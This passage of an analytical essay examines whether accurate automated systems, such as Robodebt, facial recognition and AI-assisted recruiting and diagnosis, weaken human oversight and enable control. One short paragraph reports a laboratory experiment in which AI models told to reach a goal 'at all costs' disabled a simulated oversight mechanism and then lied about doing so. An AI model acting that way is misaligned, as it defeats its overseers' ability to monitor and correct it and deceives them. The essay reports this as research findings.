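### A serious harm or ordinary administration?

A defender of the correct version could call it competent government. Tax offices already collect pay records. If the department knew a person's earnings every fortnight, it could pay her the right amount at the time, and she would never face a demand for money she had long since spent. Parliament could tell the department to write off small debts and delay recovery in cases of hardship, without restoring the discretion of individual officials. Discretion has drawbacks of its own, since a recipient's treatment may depend on which official picks up her file.

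Much of this is persuasive. Several of the Commission's recommendations would improve even a scheme that made no mistakes. They include telephone and in-person contact, clear explanations, no debt recovery during a dispute, and a six-year limit on claims. These are ordinary reforms that a government could adopt while keeping the automated checks.

Carney is less satisfied with the reforms that followed Robodebt. He argues that they protect individual rights better and may do something about wider harms, but do little about the more powerful structural causes, and he points to the imbalance of power when governments automate human services. The correct version partly supports his concern, because a recipient who needs the money can't realistically leave the system and its output has legal force. But it would still govern only welfare payments, which is much less than pervasive control. The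 remaining harm looks like poor administration as long as the scheme stays in one office, but it would become more serious if the government extended the scheme to other services, as it did in the faultless office.

The Robodebt evidence does not show that accuracy would lead a government to take that step, but it does show that a government eager for savings may extend an automated system even when it is inaccurate. Ministers added two more financial years to the original three before the 2016 launch had produced any results.

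### Malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malfunctions from systemic risks, a split that roughly matches the one between harms that the accident model can explain and harms that it can't. The malfunctions are reliability problems and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, if at all. The systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

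A classification of harms that judges reliability by what a system's developer or user intends would count Robodebt's bugs as malfunctions but hardly its averaging, because the department intended the averaging. Such a classification can therefore miss a serious error when the system's owner is wrong.

The definition of loss of control leaves a different kind of gap. Bengio and colleagues restrict their discussion to active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight. In a footnote, they mention passive loss of control, in which people give up control by relying too heavily on AI for important decisions, and say that the section on autonomy partly covers similar scenarios. The passive kind is much closer to the perfect machine concern because it requires neither a rebellious system nor a hidden goal.

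The evidence is strongest for reliability failures, which leave identifiable incidents. Lawyers have submitted briefs citing cases that don't exist. In one study, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The evidence of active loss of control available by the end of 2025 came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about doing so.

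The findings on systemic risks are more mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On autonomy, one clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI support had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A survey of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores for critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

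The failure to correct wrong suggestions would disappear if the suggestions were always right. The doctors' loss of skill could occur even with a flawless tool, and perhaps more easily, but it would harm patients only when the tool was unavailable or when someone needed to judge its work. Neither study shows people losing control of an institution. Bengio and colleagues say it is highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could add up to broad effects on society.

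This difference in evidence is partly due to how easily each harm can be shown. A single false citation proves a reliability failure, but showing that people have gradually lost the ability to decide for themselves takes years of data, much of which AI companies hold. Weak evidence for the slower harm is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it, but it is also no reason to believe in it.

### Failures that people can see

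An optimist can conclude from accidents that visible failures provoke correction. In 2026, developers paused some training after AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. Developers can respond this way because an incident gives them something specific to investigate and fix.

Robodebt supports the optimist only in part. Its failures were front-page news by January 2017, but the department kept averaging incomes until November 2019. JURIST quotes a 2022 report that criticised the government's resistance to change "in the face of unequivocal evidence" of harm. The department stopped only after someone challenged a false debt in a court it couldn't ignore, and even then it tried to end the case without a ruling. Critics could point to visible failures, but they also needed an institution with the power to act on them.

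An accurate version of Robodebt would have been much harder to challenge. Masterton could challenge her debt because the department had no proper evidence of what she had earned in each fortnight. If it had held her actual pay records, any debt would have been correct and she would have had no case. A recipient who objected to the monitoring itself, or to having no one to talk to, would have had to persuade Parliament to change a system that was working as the law required.

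## Facial recognition: what changes when the error rate falls

Nobody has run an accurate version of Robodebt, so we can only guess what one would do. Facial recognition allows a comparison, because the software made many mistakes when campaigners first objected to it and now makes far fewer. Some of those campaigners wanted it to work equally well on everyone, while others wanted governments to ban it even if it worked.

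Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to the lists from other photographs. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match. A phone or a passport gate compares a face with a single stored photograph. Most of the dispute is about identification systems, which compare a face with a whole gallery, such as a police force's mugshots, and can be used on people who don't know they are on camera.

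### The case against inaccurate software

The best-known evidence of error comes from a related task, guessing whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that do this. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while doing badly on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.

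Buolamwini and Gebru reported that the three programs misclassified the gender of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (MIT News, 2018) reports that two of the programs were wrong more than 46% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The photographs were also easy to classify, with good light and people facing the camera.

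Those figures are now out of date, and they measured errors in classifying gender, not how often software mistakes one person for another. A program could label a woman as a man and still match her correctly to her passport photo. But the pattern across groups has lasted. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports tests of three gender classifiers, two of them commercial, on a different set of photographs. All three were least accurate for African-American women.

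Identification errors have put innocent people in jail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a still from a shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Both are Black, as are most people in the known American cases.

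In Williams's case, the witness identification failed as well as the software. Detectives showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft, and she picked him out. Police searches also work differently from a passport gate. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents the US government's tests of the technology, distinguishes automatic identification, which reports only scores above a threshold, from investigation, which can set the threshold at zero and return a list of the most similar faces for a person to review. If the thief isn't in the gallery, an investigative search still returns somebody, however good the algorithm is. A better algorithm may even find a more convincing lookalike, which would make the witness's job harder.

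### How accurate it is now

Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms on photographs that their developers haven't seen. In a gallery search, NIST counts false negatives, where the algorithm fails to find someone who is in the gallery, and false positives, where it returns a match for someone who isn't. Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the threshold used.

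Grother is fairly generous on whether face recognition is a solved problem. He says a search will succeed every time if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the gallery contains a reasonably recent photograph of the person, and the search image is unmanipulated and of decent quality. To show how far the technology has come, he put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using later and earlier photographs. In the 2026 version of the exercise, algorithms found him from a picture in full profile. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries, though identical twins are also still a problem.

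Published test results are consistent with his account, although vendors tend to publicise the ones that flatter them. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that a competitor achieved the best result in one NIST test, with a miss rate of 0.12% on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, at a threshold that allowed false positives in 0.3% of searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs were more than 40% lower in NIST's latest tests than with its 2025 submission.

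Mugshots and visa photographs are much easier to match than a face at the far end of a street. Grother warns that two strangers can get a high similarity score when an image is tiny, such as 32 by 24 pixels. So a police force can buy one of the best algorithms and still get bad results if its cameras are poor.

The gaps between groups haven't closed everywhere either. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an example in which the false-positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. The gallery contained over three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to make a false match, but that can't explain a 200-fold gap. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the disparity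 by choosing a different product. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that better photography won't remove these differences, because they occur even with pristine images. One cause can be that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

### A million faces a day

Suppose a city's cameras scan one million faces a day, and 100 of them belong to people on a list of wanted suspects. For simplicity, assume the software recognises all 100. The false-match rate here is the share of other people it wrongly matches to someone on the list.

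| Each day | False-match rate of 0.1% | False-match rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people recognised | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9% | 91% |
| Faces scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At the higher error rate, an officer who responds to an alert will usually stop an innocent person, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of the people who aren't wanted. The lower rate removes 99% of those false alarms, so most alerts lead the officer to the right person, and someone who objected only to false alarms would have little left to object to. But the cameras still scan a million people to find 100. If the city records each face with a time and place, and can match the faces to names, it can locate all million people at either error rate.

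Putting names to them takes a much bigger gallery, and accuracy makes a large difference here. Some software searches a gallery by making one comparison after another. If each comparison has a chance $m$ of a false match and the gallery holds $N$ people, the chance of at least one false match in a search is roughly $1-(1-m)^N$. This is approximate because it treats the comparisons as independent, and NIST notes that some algorithms don't search this way. The lower rate in the table fits a list of 100 people and an $m$ of one in ten million. If the city used the same software with a gallery of one million residents, about 9.5% of searches would bring up a wrong name. With a false match rate 100 times lower, that would fall to 0.1%. A city can therefore look for a few people with fairly poor software, but it needs very good software to keep track of everybody.

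London already has a version of the table's right-hand column, though without the citywide log. The Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. In its annual report on the technology, the force said it had scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. That is a false-alert rate of about 0.0003%. Eight of the ten were for Black people, so the disparity persists, though it affects very few people. The force says it immediately deletes the data of anyone who doesn't match.

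Police use of live cameras has grown as the figures have improved. In August 2025, the British government announced ten new camera vans for seven other forces, and in January 2026 it announced plans for a fleet of 50. In the United States, immigration agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025 to photograph people's faces and search government records. People could not refuse the scan, according to an official document reported on by the news site 404 Media.

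### The case against accurate software

In August 2018, six months after *Gender Shades*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger made a different objection in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. Members of Congress were angry that Amazon's software had wrongly matched some of them to other people, but Hartzog and Selinger thought the greater danger was that people would find the technology too useful to refuse. They compared it to the Trojan horse. People would welcome it because it finds missing children and spares them passwords, and it would then spread into more and more parts of their lives. Hartzog and Selinger called it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented" and wanted to ban it outright.

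Their argument is close to the first steps of the perfect machine concern, in which a system spreads because it works. Faces differ from the fingerprints and phone records that governments already hold, partly because they are easier to collect. Grother, discussing fraud rather than oppression, notes that anyone can photograph a face in public or find a picture of one on social media or a company website, while a usable fingerprint or iris image is difficult to obtain. It is also harder for most people to hide their face in public than to leave their phone at home.

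Many dangerous technologies are worth keeping under strict rules, so the danger of facial recognition doesn't by itself justify a ban. An essay on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that the technology can't deliver its most advertised benefits without surveillance everywhere. If a city wants to find a kidnapped child within minutes, the cameras must already be in place and checking the face of everyone who walks past. A rule can limit whom the police search for, but the equipment will still be able to find anyone. Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, adds that harmless uses prepare the public for harmful ones. People who board planes by face scan may be less likely to object to the same cameras outside a town hall.

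This last claim is a prediction about public opinion and could be wrong. People have accepted fingerprint readers on their phones for years without asking for fingerprint checks in the street. The point about infrastructure is harder to rebut because it depends on how the system works, not on how people will feel about it.

Other critics have taken up the distinction. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, agrees with Hartzog and Selinger and thinks the technology has so few legitimate uses that governments should control it as tightly as nuclear waste. Selinger and Brenda Leong's survey, *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), discusses the harms of "perfect facial surveillance" separately from accuracy standards and unequal error rates.

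### What China's police bought

Hartzog and Selinger were making a forecast. The most detailed test of whether facial recognition helps a government control its people is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues. They examined whether Chinese authorities buy the technology in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest.

The data on unrest cover 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. The data on purchases come from a search of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. The search found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

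They then compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests officials were reacting to it.

A third factor, such as fast economic growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it gives a police department no reason of its own to order software. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Using only the predicted unrest, the economists estimated an effect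 of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This figure is somewhat fragile because the method splits the data at random. When they repeated it with 100 random starting points, the median estimate was 0.241.

Testing whether the software works is harder, because the places that buy the most of it are the ones with the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how places with more or less of it responded to the same kind of weather. Leaving out the control variables and a very small direct effect of the software, their main estimate is

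$$\text{unrest} = 0.92\,W - 0.23\,(W \times A)$$

where $W$ measures how favourable the weather is to unrest and $A$ is the stock of facial-recognition contracts that local security agencies had already signed. Each is in standard deviations from its average. In a prefecture with an average stock, favourable weather of one unit raises unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture one unit above average, it raises unrest by 0.69, which is a quarter less. When agencies had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the two together cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

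Two further checks support the result. Contracts for the same technology with banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably isn't just due to some places being richer or better run. Past unrest also didn't change the effect of the weather.

Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that no longer depends on human police, a possibility raised in arguments about gradual disempowerment. Firms that won a security contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. These firms also became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which they call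 "AI-tocracy".

The finding that the technology weakens unrest is less certain than the finding that unrest leads to purchases. In two of the four versions of the test, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The test uses both the weather, which is effectively random, and the stock of contracts, which isn't. The unrest data depend on what journalists report, although the economists found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They also say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

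A bigger gap for the perfect machine concern is that the study counts contracts and does not measure how often the software was right. Chinese firms held the top four places in a NIST accuracy ranking that the economists cite, so the products were probably good by the standards of the time. But a potential protester who believes the cameras will recognise her may stay at home whether or not they can. The study shows that buying facial recognition probably helped local authorities limit unrest, but not how much of that help came from accuracy.

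### Two kinds of rule in the EU's AI Act

Williams sued Detroit, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, and under a 2024 settlement the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial-recognition result alone. His case, like Masterton's against Robodebt, depended on an error. A protester whom the software identifies correctly has no such error to challenge, and so needs a rule against the search itself.

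The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Article 15, which deals with error, requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life. These include most systems for identifying people at a distance. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions, but the article sets no minimum figure.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices however accurate the system is. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. The article also bans companies and governments from building face databases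 by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The accuracy duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for identification systems. For now, the Act restricts live facial recognition in a town square even if the system makes no errors, but sets no accuracy standard for software that searches recorded video, the method that led Detroit police to Williams.

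Hartzog and Selinger would presumably find Article 5 too weak, since its exceptions give governments a reason to install the cameras. A defender could answer that having to get a court's approval for each search is a real obstacle in a country with independent courts. Both points seem right, so the protection depends on the courts staying independent for as long as the cameras are there.

### Does control come from accuracy or from institutions?

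A sceptic can go further and say that accuracy has little to do with control. Passport gates use software as good as any police force's, yet people don't fear them. Beraja and colleagues found an effect on unrest only when security agencies bought the technology, as one would expect if the buyer matters more than the product. Secret police controlled whole countries with informers and paper files long before computers could recognise faces.

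The sceptic is right that accuracy isn't enough by itself, but it does reduce the police time that control requires. Suppose that in the city with a million daily scans, each alert takes two officers a quarter of an hour. At the higher error rate, 1,100 alerts use up 550 officer-hours a day. At the lower rate, 110 alerts use 55. The police could then scan about ten times as many faces with the same staff, or look for people they would never have bothered with before. Mistakes limit the system because somebody has to deal with them, much as the number of compliance officers once limited how many welfare debts Australia could pursue. A government that doesn't want to watch its citizens won't start just because it needs fewer officers to do it, but one that already wants to can do much more of it.

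A more hopeful argument is that precision spares bystanders. In the example, the better software saves about 990 innocent people a day from a false alarm. A police force that can find a particular suspect also has less reason to search everyone in a neighbourhood.

In politics, the benefit of greater accuracy depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Suppose that 20 organisers lead a weekly march of 2,000 people, and the authorities want it to stop. If they would have arrested the whole crowd, accurate cameras let them detain only the organisers, and the other 1,980 people are clearly better off. But if they would have tolerated the march, because mass arrests fill the jails and anger thousands of relatives, the same cameras give them an easy way to end it. The 1,980 then lose their march even though the software makes no mistake about any of them. Beraja and colleagues counted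 protests, not arrests, so their data can't show which case was more common in China.

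## An experiment with recruiters: better predictions, less checking

Many institutions that use AI have a person review its recommendations. A police officer compares the face in an alert with the person on the street, and a recruiter reads the application that the software recommends rejecting. This review protects people only if the reviewer actually checks the recommendation, and she has less reason to check as the system improves.

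### When checking stops paying

The earlier welfare example assumed that a review catches every error, but real reviewers miss some. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision, and $d$ the share of errors that a check catches. Checking then pays only while the error rate is above

$$\frac{c}{d \times L}$$

Suppose that software recommends which job applicants to interview. Reading an application properly costs the firm £2 of a recruiter's time, a wrong decision costs it £20, and the recruiter catches half of the software's errors. Checking therefore saves the firm money only if the software is wrong more than 20% of the time. If the software is right 75% of the time, the recruiter should check everything, and 12.5 wrong decisions get through in every 100. If it is right 85% of the time, she should check nothing, and 15 get through. The better software leads to more mistakes,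 yet the firm's total cost falls from £450 to £300 per 100 applications. To make fewer mistakes than with the weaker version, the firm would need software that is right more than 87.5% of the time.

Nobody in this example is lazy, but the calculation includes only the firm's costs. A rejected applicant may lose far more than £20 and has no say in how long the recruiter spends on her. If checking takes the recruiter effort while the firm bears the loss from mistakes, the recruiter may stop checking sooner than the firm would like.

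*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who can see how certain each of the software's predictions is and check only the doubtful cases. The software gives each applicant a score $s$ between 0 and 1, with density $as^{a-1}$ for suitable applicants and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for unsuitable ones. When $a=1$, both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the software is useless. As $a$ grows, suitable applicants cluster near 1 and unsuitable ones near 0. The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that the applicant is suitable. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and she can guarantee one by making an effort that reduces her payoff by $C$. She therefore makes the effort only when the probability lies between $C$ and $1-C$.

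Here is what the model predicts if half the applicants are suitable and $C$ is 0.2:

| Accuracy of the software alone | Applications the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 98% | 3% | 0.6% |

Mistakes are rarest when the software is either useless or nearly perfect. They are rare with useless software only because the model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that a fallible recruiter would make more mistakes with useless software, but better software could still make the results worse over part of the range.

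### What 181 recruiters did

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters and gave each 44 applications for a software engineering job. He asked them to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answer for every applicant. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

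Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the truth. They read in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They reviewed four applications without AI and eight with it, getting feedback after each, and then 32 that counted. He left out 19 people who failed an attention check.

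For each AI, the figures below are his estimated effect added to the average for the group without AI. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
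| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The clearest results concern behaviour. Recruiters with the better AI followed its advice more often than those with the weaker one and spent 11 fewer seconds on each application, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A recruiter who followed the advice may still have read the application carefully and agreed, rather than accepting it blindly. Recruiters in every group made about eight clicks to open parts of an application.

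The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters made almost the same share of correct decisions with either imperfect AI, and the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI made recruiters less accurate rests on the score, where the gap is about 0.2 points and the p-value is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the control variables. The weaker AI's advantage came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

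The paper's title, "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", is also a little misleading, because recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the weaker AI worked harder than everyone else. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't predict this, because in the model a recruiter with no useful software makes the most effort. Recruiters with good AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though that difference could be chance too. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions, which the data don't support.

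### Should anyone have been checking?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. The better AI was right about 85% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to 74.4% when a recruiter had the final say. Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. He cites a long line of research in which people do better with a good algorithm than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

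The published averages let us roughly estimate what the recruiters added. In every 100 applications, those with the 75% AI overruled it about 47 times and ended up with 75 correct decisions. They must therefore have overruled about 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of its 75 right ones, so their corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. Recruiters with the 85% AI overruled it about 26 times, correcting 8 of its 15 errors and wrongly rejecting 18 correct recommendations. This fits the idea that they checked less carefully. But catching 24 of 25 errors is suspiciously good for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

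Only one group of recruiters worked with a perfect AI. Their instructions said that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it in 15% of cases and were wrong every time they did, so they would have done better to check it less.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some" mistakes. He suspects that people responded to these words and ignored the percentages. The practice rounds wouldn't have made the difference in accuracy much clearer, since in eight applications an 85% AI makes about one error and a 75% AI makes two. Collins expects the result on accuracy to disappear if someone repeats the experiment, though he is more hopeful that the results on time and effort would hold up. If the wording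 did cause the difference, an employer might keep recruiters alert by describing a good AI more modestly.

His case for removing the recruiters is strong when the only aim is to predict a known quantity. But in ordinary hiring, an employer may care about things the software has no data on, and applicants can use websites that help them write résumés to suit it. Someone also has to notice if the software stops working.

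However, a reviewer who sees one case at a time may be bad at noticing that a tool performs poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been using it routinely without recognising how poor it was.

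### Fact-checkers and doctors

In later experiments, people sometimes ignored good advice and sometimes followed bad advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true. Participants could search the web, and an AI gave them the probability that each statement was true. When a well-calibrated AI gives a probability of 95%, a person who agrees with it will be right 95% of the time. Participants did worse than that when the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

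They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but this did little damage. People given the AI's assessment were more accurate overall than people without it. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. In a 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model they used in 2024, with GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still handle some cases, but the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

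Doctors show the same reluctance. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on each case and the others spent 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

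Doctors also follow advice they should reject. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A system in clinical use would make far fewer errors, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice.

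One possible reason for the difference is how hard the AI's output is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The formula also implies less checking when checking costs more. If reading an application cost £4 instead of £2, checking would stop paying for itself once the error rate fell to 40%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when it marks a spot on an image, which they can inspect quickly, and less when it offers a complete diagnosis, which takes almost as much reasoning to check as to produce. Nobody has tested this directly.

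Less human attention doesn't always lead to worse results. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard double reading. Sánchez reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a possible sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI support.

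### Endoscopists without their AI

A reviewer who stops practising may eventually be unable to check even when she wants to. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s statement about doctors losing skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and software can mark possible ones on the screen.

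Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 experienced doctors, from the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause.

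The study had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. The mix matters because, as HMP Global Learning Network reports, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found the odds 31% lower after the software arrived, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

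A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before the software and 30.0% after its removal. Six of the doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks more like ordinary variation than a general decline.

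Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. But some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few procedures in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Neither study comes close to showing that a profession, let alone a society, has lost knowledge.

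### The accuracy paradox in regulation

Chatbots raise the same problem for the public, who have no training in reviewing them. Their hallucinations, or false and unfounded claims, often sound as confident as their true ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) shows that data protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden, among others, treat greater accuracy as a central remedy. The paper argues that this can backfire, because a chatbot that is usually right can make people falsely certain, so they stop questioning it. It calls this the "accuracy paradox". It recommends that developers add other safeguards, such as having chatbots express uncertainty, while still improving accuracy.

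Li and colleagues make a legal and philosophical argument and don't measure the effect. The recruitment example shows when their argument could be true. Once people stop checking, a more accurate chatbot may leave them with more false beliefs than a less accurate one that they did check, but only until its errors become rare enough. A regulator that pushed accuracy beyond that point would reduce false beliefs.

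Part of Li and colleagues' argument would still apply to a chatbot that never stated a falsehood. Such a chatbot could mislead people by presenting one side of a dispute as the consensus or leaving out important details, and someone who no longer consults other sources would be unlikely to notice. However, Li and colleagues count such answers as hallucinations, so under their broad definition these are still errors, and a regulator could respond by measuring accuracy more broadly.

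The evidence for their remedies is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that people who had to judge a case themselves did best when they saw the AI's actual probability, which supports showing uncertainty. Explanations are less promising. Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Checking a sample instead

These studies are fairly good evidence that accuracy weakens oversight by individuals, although people also often trust an accurate system too little. They are much weaker evidence that a faultless system causes harm. The radiologists made errors when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and the recruiters with the perfect AI made the fewest mistakes. The drop in adenoma detection affected patients only when doctors worked without the software.

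An institution can also monitor a system after it stops paying to check every case. With an error rate of 0.5%, the welfare office had no financial reason to review all of its million decisions. But it could review a random 2,000 of them at £10 each, which would cost £20,000 and find about ten errors. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 2%, a sample of the same size would contain about 40 errors, far too many to be chance. The office would have good evidence of the fault for 0.2% of the cost of a full review.

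Such an audit needs only a few reviewers, so it wouldn't preserve a workforce that could take over from the system or refuse to carry out its decisions. Sánchez proposes that hospitals also consider testing how well doctors perform without AI. The faultless welfare office couldn't test its caseworkers this way because it has already let them go.

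## An economic model in which AI can be too accurate

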